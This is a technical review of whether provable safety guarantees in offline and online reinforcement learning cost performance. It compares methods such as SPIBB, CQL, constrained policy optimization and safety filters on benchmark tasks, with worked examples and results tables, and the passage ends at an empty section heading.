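Pessimism ranks actions by the lowest value that the data make plausible. For example, records might show how many patients recovered under each of three treatments. The margin in the table is √(ln(3/δ)/(2n)) for a treatment with n records. At δ = 0.05, all three lower bounds hold at once with at least 95% probability.

| Treatment | Records | Recoveries | Estimate | Margin | Lower bound |
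|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.045 | 0.655 |
| B | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.143 | 0.607 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.715 | 0.285 |

An ordinary learner picks C, although a treatment that helps only half of all patients has a one-in-sixteen chance of such a record. A pessimistic learner picks A, which may not be the best choice. If the true recovery rates are 0.70 for A and 0.74 for B, choosing A loses 0.04. Jiang and Xie show that the loss cannot exceed the best action's true value minus its lower bound, which here is 0.74 − 0.607 = 0.133. The large uncertainty about C does not affect this limit.

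For sequences of decisions, pessimistic value iteration subtracts a margin b at every update:

Q̂ₖ(s, a) = estimate of r + γ · max over a′ of Q⁻ₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

Q⁻ₖ(s, a) = Q̂ₖ(s, a) − b(s, a)

The margin must be at least as large as the estimation error, and it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. The resulting policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most twice the discounted sum of the margins that the comparison policy would meet. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy, not every policy the learner might consider. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, call this arguably the weakest assumption that suffices for learning the optimal value. However, the margins add up over time, and at γ = 0.95 a constant margin b sums to 20b, so the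 guarantee allows a loss of 40b.

A popular shortcut, reward-adjusted learning (RaMDP), subtracts κ/√n from the reward of each action with n records, where κ must be tuned. In the grid experiment, it did very well at κ = 0.003. At 0.002 or below it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 or above its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, instead of going to the goal.

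### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues proposed safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which restricts the policy instead of lowering estimated values. The user sets a threshold N. If the data contain fewer than N visits to a state-action pair, the new policy must take that action in that state with the baseline's probability. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N visits. Suppose the baseline chooses treatment A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and N is 20. If only C has fewer than 20 visits and B has a higher estimated value than A, SPIBB leaves C at 10% and gives the other 90% to B.

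The proof yields a bound on the possible loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4·V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln(2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ) ) − predicted improvement

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible absolute value of a policy, and the predicted improvement is the gain estimated using a model fitted to the data.

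A heuristic variant also lets the policy take a poorly recorded action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. If C's few records looked bad, the variant would drop C altogether. The proof does not cover this step, because so few records are no more reliable as evidence against C than as evidence for it. Yet across 100,000 randomly generated data sets, the variant did better than the proved version in most tests, including on the worst 1% of runs. The proved version was slightly ahead when a random policy had collected the data. This difference is probably because a competent baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so the actions it rarely takes are worse than average and dropping them usually helps.

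The experiments used thresholds N between 5 and 20. On the grid, where every policy's value lies between 0 and 1, N = 20 and δ = 0.05 make the first term of ζ about 128. The baseline's value was 0.4, so no policy could do worse than it by more than 0.4, and the theorem ruled nothing out. At N = 20, the algorithm still stayed safe on small data sets and came close to the optimum on large ones.

SPIBB's advantage depended on the quality of the baseline. On random problems with a poor baseline, ordinary learning and RaMDP beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst runs, because nearly any change was an improvement. When the baseline was close to the optimum, only the SPIBB methods stayed safe.

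SPIBB also requires the baseline's action probabilities, which some data, such as hospital records, does not contain. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimated them from the data and lost little performance. But the estimate weakens the guarantee. For a problem the size of the grid, it adds about 5 to the permitted loss, again on a scale from 0 to 1, even with 10,000 recorded runs.

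### A comparison over 10,000 runs

In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) tested nine algorithms on two benchmarks, running each algorithm 10,000 times per benchmark. Two of the four authors work at Siemens, and the paper names gas turbine control as an application where learning often has to rely on records alone.

The first benchmark generates a new random problem for every run, with 50 states and four actions, and the task is to reach a goal quickly. The baseline is deliberately good, with performance about 90% of the way from random play to the optimum. The second benchmark, Wet Chicken, puts a boat on a river of 5 × 5 squares that ends in a waterfall. The reward rises as the boat gets closer to the edge, but a boat that goes over starts again from the far end. The baseline steers toward the middle of the river, except for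 the 10% of the time when it acts at random. It scores 29.8, compared with 20.7 for random play and 43.1 for the optimum.

Algorithms that penalize the values of uncertain actions, such as RaMDP, had the best average performance. Algorithms that restrict the policy, such as SPIBB, did better on the 1%-CVaR (the average over the worst 1% of runs) when data were scarce. On the random problems, one value-penalizing method, DUIPI, overtook the policy-restricting algorithms once there were enough data. DUIPI estimates the variance of each action value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. It did poorly on Wet Chicken, where it estimated these variances badly. Ordinary learning's worst runs on Wet Chicken were too bad to fit on the plot, and several of the safeguarded methods also beat it on average. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that safeguards in themselves reduce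 performance.

Within the SPIBB family, a heuristic came first on both measures and both benchmarks. It belongs to a group called Soft-SPIBB, which replaces the fixed threshold with a budget. In every state, the policy must satisfy

Σ over a of e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

where π_b is the baseline and the error term e(s, a) is larger for actions with fewer records. A policy can thus change well-recorded actions a lot and others only a little. The winning heuristic, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. The 2019 version of Soft-SPIBB came next, slightly ahead of a version that Scholl and colleagues had proved safe. The original SPIBB and its heuristic variant came last.

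The ranking is weak evidence of how much performance a usable certificate sacrifices, because the researchers chose every algorithm's settings for performance alone. The proved soft version ran with δ = 1, so its guarantee held with a probability of at least zero. SPIBB ran with thresholds of 7 and 10. The algorithms designed with a proof in mind lost only slightly to the heuristics, but they ran at settings where the proofs guaranteed nothing.

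The 2019 version of Soft-SPIBB was considered provably safe for about three years, but its proof was unsound. The proof assumed that uncertainty grows by less than a factor of 1/γ from one step to the next, where γ is the discount factor. Scholl and colleagues refuted this with a state that leads to n others with equal probability. Each successor gets about 1/n of the first state's visits in the data. Since uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, it is about √n times as large in the successors. For any γ above 0.71, two successors are enough to break the assumption. On the random benchmark, they found no baseline and data set that satisfied it for any γ above 0.6.

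The repair adds a condition that the new policy must look at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the average recorded returns. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is then at most ε·G_max/(1 − γ), where G_max is the largest possible absolute return. This proof also makes a demanding assumption, that the returns recorded for each state-action pair are independent. Returns from overlapping stretches of one continuous run violate it.

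### What a useful number costs

Scholl and colleagues then asked how much data SPIBB would need for a meaningful guarantee on Wet Chicken. They allowed a loss of at most 8 points with 95% confidence. Solving the bound for N, without counting on any predicted improvement, gives

N = 32·V_max² · ln(2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ) / (ζ²·(1 − γ)²)

With 25 states, five actions, γ = 0.95 and V_max rounded to 20, the logarithm is 25.8 and N is about 2.07 million visits per state-action pair. The published figure is 1,832,114, which corresponds to a V_max of about 18.8. The baseline in this experiment acted at random 20% of the time, so it took each non-preferred action 4% of the time. A state would need about 46 million visits before one of those actions reached the published threshold. The largest data set in the experiment had one million steps, so SPIBB would have returned the baseline, and the researchers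 left it out.

Even with enough data, the guarantee would have been weak. The baseline with 20% random actions scores 29.5, and the guarantee allows a loss of 8, so it ensures a score of only 21.5, compared with 20.7 for random play and 43.1 for the optimum.

The proved soft version can reach the same guaranteed level with any amount of data, because a small ε keeps the policy close to the baseline. More data allow larger changes within the same budget. The table shows its results with ε = 0.01 beside those of DUIPI. The proved version here uses an error bound that accounts for the variance of the returns, which performed better than the standard bound.

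| Recorded steps | Proved soft version, worst 1% of runs | Its guaranteed level | DUIPI, worst 1% of runs | Its estimated lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 500,000 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With up to 50,000 steps, the proved version barely improved on the baseline. Making the guarantee stricter slowed it further. Halving ε raised the guaranteed level to 25.5 but lowered the result at one million steps from 35.4 to 33.2. DUIPI did better on both measures at 500,000 steps and above, and its lower bound was nearly exact. But that bound isn't certified, because DUIPI ignores correlations between its estimates and assumes that the values follow a normal distribution, and nobody has proved that the resulting errors are small. Every bound in the table held in every run,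 which suggests that the proved one is much looser than necessary.

Later proofs reduce the amount of data required, but not enough to make it practical. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, rewrote each action with many possible outcomes as a chain of steps with two outcomes each. This replaces the factor 2^|S| inside the logarithm with a much smaller one. For Wet Chicken, their simpler formula gives about 1.18 million visits instead of 2.07 million. The saving grows with the number of states, and with 100 states and four actions the formula requires about a fifth as many visits as the original. But a 100-state problem still needs more than 10 million samples per state-action pair for a permitted loss of 0.1 on a scale where V_max is 1. Wienhöft and colleagues call this "infeasible in practice" and tune N instead, as others had done. The tighter formulas still helped,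 because they allow a lower N with the same guarantee. On the grid, their best version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as standard SPIBB.

Knowing which states are unsafe can also help. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) assume that the user can supply this information. They combine it with the recorded data to build a shield, which limits the policy to actions that are safe with high probability, and then improve the policy within those limits. Shielding improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when there was little data. A restriction can thus improve performance if it removes actions that a learner with little data would misjudge.

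### Methods with neural networks

SPIBB counts visits, but a robot with continuous joint angles never visits exactly the same state twice. Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar states the data contain, though no theorem covers this measure. On a simulated helicopter, with a threshold of 8 or more, the policy beat the baseline both on average and in the worst 10% of runs, while an ordinary deep learner did worse than the baseline on average.

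The best-known deep method that started from a theorem is conservative Q-learning (CQL), from 2020. To the usual loss it adds the penalty

α · ( average over s of log Σ over a of exp Q(s, a) − average over recorded (s, a) of Q(s, a) )

The first term pushes down high values, and the second pushes up the values of recorded actions. If a state has one recorded action with value 5 and two unrecorded ones with values 4 and 9, about 98% of the downward push falls on the 9. By the theorem, for a large enough α, the learned value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value, so the learned value would itself be a certificate.

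The α needed to guarantee a lower bound depends on the visit counts and on constants that limit the sampling error, and nobody knows those constants for a real robot or patient. In practice, researchers pick the α that scores best and train a neural network that fits the data only approximately, so the resulting estimate may not be a lower bound. Raising α far enough would guarantee one, but the policy would then do little more than imitate the records.

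Three simpler methods do without such a theorem:

- TD3+BC (2021) trains the policy to maximize λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², so it pays a penalty for moving away from the recorded action a.
- IQL (2021) never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. It estimates how well the better recorded actions turned out and imitates those more strongly.
- ReBRAC (2023) builds on TD3+BC and penalizes distance from the data in the value estimates too. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) lists its other changes as larger networks, larger batches and layer normalization, a standard way to stabilize training.

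The usual benchmark is D4RL, a collection of recorded data from simulated robots and other tasks. Its scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. *UNIQ* (2026) lists results for nine D4RL data sets on walking and running, and the next table gives the averages. SAC-N and EDAC train many value networks and use the lowest of their estimates. EDAC also trains the networks to differ from one another.

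| Method | How it treats poorly recorded actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Copies the recorded actions | 50.4 |
| TD3+BC | Penalizes the policy for leaving the data | 76.4 |
| CQL | Lowers the values of unrecorded actions | 78.3 |
| IQL | Evaluates recorded actions only | 81.6 |
| SAC-N | Uses the lowest of many value estimates | 83.5 |
| ReBRAC | Penalizes both the policy and the values | 89.7 |
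| EDAC | Like SAC-N, with more varied networks | 92.9 |

*UNIQ* introduces a method that averages 85.2, so on these numbers the paper is wrong to claim that the method surpasses ReBRAC. Averages also hide failures on individual data sets, such as one for a hopping robot where SAC-N scored 40.8 and plain imitation scored 53.5.

None of these methods has a usable certificate, so the table cannot show a performance gap between certified and uncertified methods. The closest to a theoretical contender is ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic, 2022). It looks for the policy with the largest improvement over the baseline under the least favorable value function that still fits the data. Copying the baseline always gives zero improvement, so the chosen policy should never do worse than the baseline if the true value function is among those considered. In its original tests, ATAC outperformed the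 leading methods of the time on a range of D4RL tasks. But its implementation updates the value estimates in the ordinary step-by-step way, and Jiang and Xie point out that this breaks the guarantee. ATAC's results are therefore evidence that a design taken from theory can compete, but they don't show that a certified method can.

### Why the numbers disappear

A lower confidence bound needs a margin for every state and action. Linear models have a formula for this margin, but no one has proved one valid for neural networks. A common workaround treats the network's last layer as if it were a set of fixed linear features. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) warns that using linear bounds with arbitrary network features "can produce misleading confidence".

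The proofs usually also assume Bellman completeness, which means that applying the value update to any function the network can represent gives another function it can represent. This assumption is hard to check, and Jiang and Xie note that a larger network may violate it more than a smaller one.

A user could instead ignore how the policy was trained and certify the finished policy on separate records. Importance sampling does this by weighting each recorded run by the product of π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) over all its steps, where π is the new policy and π_b is the baseline that generated the records. The weighted average reward is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value, and standard inequalities turn it into a lower bound. The policy can be a neural network of any size, but long runs are a problem. Suppose the baseline chose between two actions with equal probability and the new policy always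 picks one particular action in each state. Over 20 steps, only about one recorded run in a million matches the new policy throughout, and all the others get a weight of zero.

Importance sampling is therefore the only approach here that gives neural networks a usable numerical guarantee, but only when there are few decisions per run or the new policy stays close to the baseline. Some of its practical versions also lack a proof. According to Simão and colleagues, they assume that the estimate follows a normal distribution, which is false for small numbers of runs.

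Without a certificate, a user needs some other way to choose between policies before running them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) shows how hard this can be. It compares CQL, TD3+BC and BCQ. BCQ is an older method that considers only actions similar to the recorded ones. Long-run value, estimated from the records, was 23% above the baseline for CQL and 10% above it for BCQ. But CQL's average immediate reward was 114% below the baseline's, and ranged from 17% above to 226% below across five training runs that differed only in random seed. BCQ's was about 1% above. These figures do not contradict each other, because a good policy may give up reward now for more later. But an operator with only the records cannot tell whether the CQL policy is the best or the worst of the three.

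Benchmark scores avoid this problem because researchers can run each policy in the simulator, but they also use the simulator to choose settings. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) searched over eight combinations of settings for IQL and tuned ReBRAC's two penalties one after the other. A hospital could not try eight policies on patients, so these scores probably overstate what the heuristics would achieve on records alone. Scores for SPIBB with a tuned threshold are probably too high for the same reason.

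### Which part of pessimism succeeded

Roughly speaking, pessimism succeeded as an idea while its certificates failed, but this holds only if "pessimism" means more than lowering the estimated values of uncertain actions. That narrower technique has a mixed record. *Flow Q-Learning* tuned ReBRAC's policy penalty first because it generally matters far more than the value penalty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) sets the value penalty to zero because its effect is marginal. In *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the improvement came from changing how the policy imitates the data. Replacing ReBRAC's plain imitation term with IQL's weighted one gave better results on six of nine data sets and worse results on one.

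EDAC is the main evidence on the other side. It has the highest average in the table, and it uses the lowest of many estimates, which is in effect a lower confidence bound without a proof. Nearly all the successful methods follow the broader principle that a policy should not rely on actions with little data behind them, but they apply it through penalties that theory supports only weakly. For example, a common penalty uses the logarithm of π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), and a value of 5 still lets the new policy take an action about 148 times as often as the baseline.

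The certificates failed because there was too little data, not because the algorithms perform badly. The proved soft version came close to the best heuristic in its family when its settings were chosen for performance. When the settings were strict enough to guarantee 21.5 points on Wet Chicken, it needed hundreds of thousands of records to improve much on the baseline, even though the problem has only 125 state-action pairs.

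## Does provable safety during trial-and-error learning cost performance?

In simulated control tasks, the best provably safe learners now perform about as well as uncertified ones, and sometimes better. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated quadrotors to follow a vertical loop whose top lies above a forbidden ceiling. Their certified method never crossed the ceiling in 10,000 test flights, and its position error was about half that of the safest heuristic. Older certified methods did worse than that heuristic because they ruled out many safe actions. All of these methods need an accurate model of the machine and a safe state to start from, which many applications lack.

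### A budget for violations

Constrained-cost methods look for the policy π that solves

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total safety cost and d the budget. The simplest approach subtracts a fixed penalty, so that the agent maximizes r − λc for a weight λ that the engineer picks. If λ is too low, violations pay off. If it is too high, the agent avoids anything that looks risky.

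Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_c − d))

If the budget is 25 and the average cost is 40, the penalty rises after every update by an amount that depends on the step size η. It falls once the average cost drops below 25. The penalty rises only after the agent exceeds the budget, so violations during training are part of how the method works.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO, 2017) changes the policy only slightly at each update. Among the small changes whose estimated cost stays within the budget, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. The cost estimate is approximate, so the new policy can still exceed the budget.

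In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. In OpenAI's tests, simple Lagrangian methods stayed within the safety limit more reliably than CPO, although CPO had the more elaborate theory. This ranking depends on the underlying learning algorithm. In newer tests with different algorithms, Lagrangian methods have often exceeded the limit by more than CPO did.

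Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, add a theorem to the budget approach. Their agent keeps track of its remaining budget and learns a separate estimate of the lowest future cost it can expect after each action. If its planned mix of actions would cost more than the remaining budget, the algorithm mixes in the action that looks safest. The expected discounted cost is then at most

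d + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

where Δ is the largest error in the cost estimate over all states and actions. At γ = 0.99 the second term is 200Δ. An error of 0.05 in a single state could therefore add 10 to the bound, which was the whole budget on four of their six test tasks. Nobody knows Δ for a neural network, so the theorem gives no usable number, much like the one behind CQL.

ProSh did well in tests on six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with three random seeds per algorithm. Its average cost was usually within the budget, while the Lagrangian methods exceeded it on most tasks. On a running robot, ProSh also earned more reward than CPO. On two tasks that involved driving past hazards to a goal, it earned less than CPO and the related method FOCOPS, but both went over budget, so part of their advantage came from violations that ProSh avoided. The only other consistently safe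 algorithm, PPO-Saute, earned the highest reward on a hopping robot but almost none on the two goal tasks.

A budget also permits policies that a strict rule would forbid. In an example by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the best policy chooses between two actions by coin toss, so its expected cost is exactly the permitted 0.5. A method that tolerates no violation would block the riskier action and lose the reward that action brings.

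### A filter for a car approaching a wall

Methods that allow no violations usually rely on a safety filter. Suppose a car heading toward a wall can brake at up to 5 m/s², and its computer chooses a new acceleration every half second. At speed v, the car needs v²/10 meters to stop. The states in which the wall is at least that far away form a control-invariant set, because full braking always keeps the car inside it.

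The car is now 52 meters from the wall at 20 m/s, and the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². The filter works as follows:

1. It predicts the next state. After half a second, the car would be traveling at 21 m/s, 41.75 meters from the wall.
2. It computes the stopping distance from there, which is 21²/10 = 44.1 meters.
3. The car could no longer stop in time, so the filter rejects the proposal.
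4. It substitutes an action that passes the same test.

Krasowski and colleagues classify the methods by how they correct the action. Action replacement can use any safe action, such as full braking. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, which here means accelerating at about 0.93 m/s². Action masking lets the policy choose only from the safe range, between −5 and 0.93 m/s².

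A control barrier function replaces the yes-or-no test with a gradual limit. For the car, it can be the spare distance h = d − v²/10, where d is now the distance to the wall. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

so the spare distance may shrink only in proportion to what is left of it. In the example h is 12 meters. With α = 1 per second, the car must already brake at 2 m/s² or harder, while α = 2 still lets it accelerate at up to 1 m/s². Both settings prevent a crash, but the lower one makes the car slow down earlier.

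The size of the control-invariant set has a larger effect. Suppose the engineers can prove only that gentle braking at 2 m/s² works. The stopping distance at 20 m/s is then 100 meters instead of 40, so the car has to start slowing down 60 meters earlier. The brakes haven't changed, but the filter rejects safe actions that nobody has proved safe. In the extreme case, the only provably safe action is to do nothing. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of an automated vehicle that stands at the side of the road forever.

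### Finding a large safe set

For the car, a single formula describes the largest possible safe set, but most machines have no such formula. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes the set on a grid, working backward from the failures. With 100 grid points per dimension, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 points and one with ten needs 10²⁰. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four dimensions, while *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts it at six.

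The alternatives also have limits. Shields, in the original sense, are filters that a program builds from a specification in formal logic, but they work only for systems with few discrete states. Barrier functions apply to many continuous systems, but the time to find a valid one can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Set-based reachability analysis encloses all possible future states in simple geometric shapes. Its computing time usually grows only polynomially, but the shapes also contain states that cannot occur, which makes the filter more cautious.

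With a backup policy, engineers don't have to compute a control-invariant set in advance. They prove safety only for a small base set of states, such as those where the car is standing still, and fix a backup policy that should lead there, such as braking. Before accepting an action, the filter simulates the backup policy to check that it could still reach the base set without an accident. The states from which the backup policy succeeds form a control-invariant set, because after each step the remaining steps still lead safely to the base set.

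How much freedom this leaves depends on the quality of the backup policy and on how far ahead the filter looks. If the filter in the car looks only two seconds ahead, the car can never exceed 10 m/s, even a kilometer from the wall, because it could not stop within two seconds from a higher speed. Looking further ahead enlarges the safe set but requires more computation at every step.

### A learned backup policy on a quadrotor

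Engineers usually write backup policies by hand, and these often recover from only a small share of the recoverable states. Yun and colleagues instead train one by reinforcement learning. The reward is βᴺ if the policy reaches the base set safely after N steps, and zero if it fails. At β = 0.99, the reward is 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100, so the policy learns to recover quickly and from as many states as possible.

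The quadrotor's base set is a small region around hovering at a height of two meters, and a standard linear controller provably keeps the quadrotor inside it. The learned backup policy needs no certificate, because the filter simulates the policy from the current state to check whether it works. If the policy is poorly trained, the safe set is small and the quadrotor flies too cautiously, but the safety proof still holds.

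The second phase freezes the backup policy and trains the task policy with the filter as its final layer. At every step, the filter simulates the backup trajectory and calculates how the current action would shift each point along it. This gives 110 linear inequalities that the quadrotor's four control inputs must satisfy. The filter selects the permitted action closest to the one proposed. Because the calculation is differentiable, training can account for how the filter will change each action.

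Both test tasks have target paths that leave the safe region, so any safe policy must deviate from the target. In the first, the target for a simple vehicle with three state variables is a wave that swings 2.5 meters to each side, but the vehicle must stay within 1.8 meters of the center of its lane. In the second, the target for a quadrotor with ten state variables is a loop that rises to a height of 3.5 meters, but the ceiling is at 3 meters. Yun and colleagues trained every method with 10 random seeds and tested each policy in 1,000 episodes. The errors in the table are averages over the middle half of the seeds. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard learning algorithm.

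| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Barrier function (CBF-RL) | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
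| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Hand-written backup policy | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Learned backup policy | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The last two rows differ only in the backup policy, so they show the effect of a larger safe set most clearly. The hand-written policy recovered from 60% of sampled states relevant to the loop, and the learned policy recovered from 84%. For states just below the ceiling, the figures were 35.5% and 69.3%. With the learned policy, the position error fell by more than half and the quadrotor stayed safe in every episode.

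The barrier-function method was at a disadvantage on the quadrotor because its filter could not use rotation to avoid the ceiling. Thrust affects height more directly than rotation does, so the barrier condition involved only thrust. Yun and colleagues also clipped the filter's output to the motors' limits, which the original method does not do, so its 100% on the quadrotor is closer to a test result than to a proven guarantee. Model predictive shielding, which switches entirely to a backup policy when a proposed action fails the safety check, broke the lane limit in 2.2% of episodes, although it is one of the provable methods.

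The Lagrangian method and CPO both had a budget of zero, which would have ruled out violations if met exactly, but neither came close. The strongest heuristic, the plain one with a high penalty, was safe in every lane episode, with about twice the sideways error of the learned backup policy. On the quadrotor, its worst violation was 4 millimeters, and it followed the loop more closely than every certified method except the new one. Before that method existed, anyone who could tolerate an occasional small overshoot had good reason to choose the heuristic.

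But the comparison probably underestimates the heuristics. Yun and colleagues tried only two penalty weights, 1 and 1,000, and a value in between may work better. The low-penalty policy followed the loop less closely than the certified policy, even though only the certified policy had to stay below the ceiling. A ceiling cannot improve the best possible tracking, so the low-penalty policy must have fallen well short of what it could achieve. The heuristics also shared most of their training settings with the certified method, and those settings may not have suited them. The results are strong evidence that a certified method can perform well on this task, but weaker evidence that a heuristic cannot.

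With the filter switched off after training, the best quadrotor policy crossed the ceiling in every episode, by half a meter on average, so it had not learned to be safe by itself. Yun and colleagues also added the filter to a policy that had trained without it. That policy was always safe, but its position error was about 0.91 meters, compared with 0.50 for the policy that had trained with the filter. Adding the filter only after training therefore reduced performance much more than using it throughout training.

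The method required a moderate amount of computation. On a single graphics processor, training took 40 minutes for the backup policy and about 13 hours for the task policy. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds, and the quadrotor needs one every 20 milliseconds. Adding two walls to the task raised the number of inequalities to 312 but lengthened the task policy's training by only 13%. The quadrotor was again safe in every episode, with a position error of 0.74 meters.

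### When a filter costs nothing

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter has no long-run cost compared with the best policy that is always safe. A perfect filter φ leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. An action is safe here if it keeps the system inside the largest possible control-invariant set. The proof treats the filter as part of the environment, where the best achievable value satisfies

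V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′) ]

In each state s, the filter φ maps the set of all possible actions onto exactly the set of safe ones, so the maximum over filtered actions equals the maximum over safe actions. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one, provided its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold. If the policy it finds is within ε of the optimum in the filtered environment, it is also within ε of the best safe policy, as long as its actions pass through the same filter.

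The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time, and that every episode starts in the safe set. It also assumes that a perfect filter exists, which is much harder to satisfy. In the car example, a filter based on full braking is perfect, but one based on gentle braking is not, so the theorem's performance guarantee doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't compare filtered agents with unfiltered ones. If the fastest route clips a wall, an agent that is allowed to hit the wall will still be faster.

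Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. The car's sensors produce 40 or 72 numbers depending on the task, far too many for an exact filter, so they trained a neural network to steer away from danger and built two approximate filters around it. The value-based filter uses the network's estimate of whether the car is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates up to 100 steps of the network's steering and allows an action only if the car can slow almost to a stop without an accident.

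Over five random seeds, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations on either task while the task policy was learning. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with CPO or unfiltered SAC. On the first task, driving to a target past four pillars, both filtered agents ended with nearly the same reward as unfiltered SAC. On the second, driving quickly around a circle inside a square wall, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster and ended with clearly more reward than the others. An unfiltered agent that pushes for speed there often hits the wall, which ends the episode, while the filtered agent keeps collecting useful experience. CPO learned much more slowly and matched the filtered agents on the first task only after further training.

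The results suggest that a good approximation is enough on these two tasks, but they do not confirm the theorem, because neither filter is perfect. The comparison also leaves out the training needed to make the filter. The evasive policy trained for two million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for each task policy, and the violation counts cover only the task policies' training. A user who trains many policies for the same environment can train the filter once and reuse it, because it does not depend on the task.

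### How filters affect learning

Krasowski and colleagues ran a broader comparison on a pendulum and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten seeds each. The quadrotor was also subject to random disturbances. Every certified method stayed safe throughout training, while the unfiltered agents still violated safety constraints after converging. On the quadrotor, action replacement earned more reward than projection or masking. When the agent received a small penalty each time the filter intervened, replacement and projection both earned more than the unfiltered average.

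That average covers five algorithms of very different quality, so beating it does not mean beating the best heuristic. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) report enough detail to compare against the best one in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They tested three learning algorithms with and without a filter, in ten runs each. SHAC learns from the exact gradients of a differentiable simulator, while SAC and PPO estimate them from trials. The boundary projection filter moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, and the ray mask filter pulls every action toward the center of the safe set. The table shows average returns, where values closer to zero are better.

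| Task | Algorithm | No filter | Boundary projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Pendulum | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| Pendulum | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| Quadrotor | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| Quadrotor | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| Energy system | SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| Energy system | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |
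| Energy system | PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |

The best filtered agent tied with the best unfiltered one on the pendulum and did worse on the quadrotor (−251 against −157). It did better on the energy system (−1,843 against −2,739), though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Filtered and unfiltered versions of the same algorithm differ much more, and in both directions. Filters greatly improved PPO's results on both balancing tasks and severely worsened SAC's on the pendulum. A user who tried only one algorithm with one filter could easily conclude that safety doesn't reduce performance at all or that it reduces it drastically.

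Walter and colleagues attribute part of the performance loss on the quadrotor to projection, which can map many different unsafe proposals to the same point on the edge of the safe set. A small change in the proposal then has no effect on what the machine does, so the learner gets no signal about which way to improve. Penalizing the distance between the proposed and executed actions restores the signal, and with this penalty the projected agent performed about as well as the unfiltered one. Krasowski and colleagues found a similar penalty helpful with other algorithms, so this part of the loss seems to come from how the filter and the learner interact rather than from the guarantee.

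Balancing tasks are also easy for filters, because the actions that keep a pendulum upright are mostly safe. The loop under the ceiling is a harder test, because the reward encourages the quadrotor to move toward the forbidden region. Filters also slow training. In the pendulum experiments by Walter and colleagues, boundary projection multiplied computing time by 4.5 to 5.1, and the ray mask by 7.5 to 9.9. They expect custom software to reduce this overhead.

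### What the proofs require

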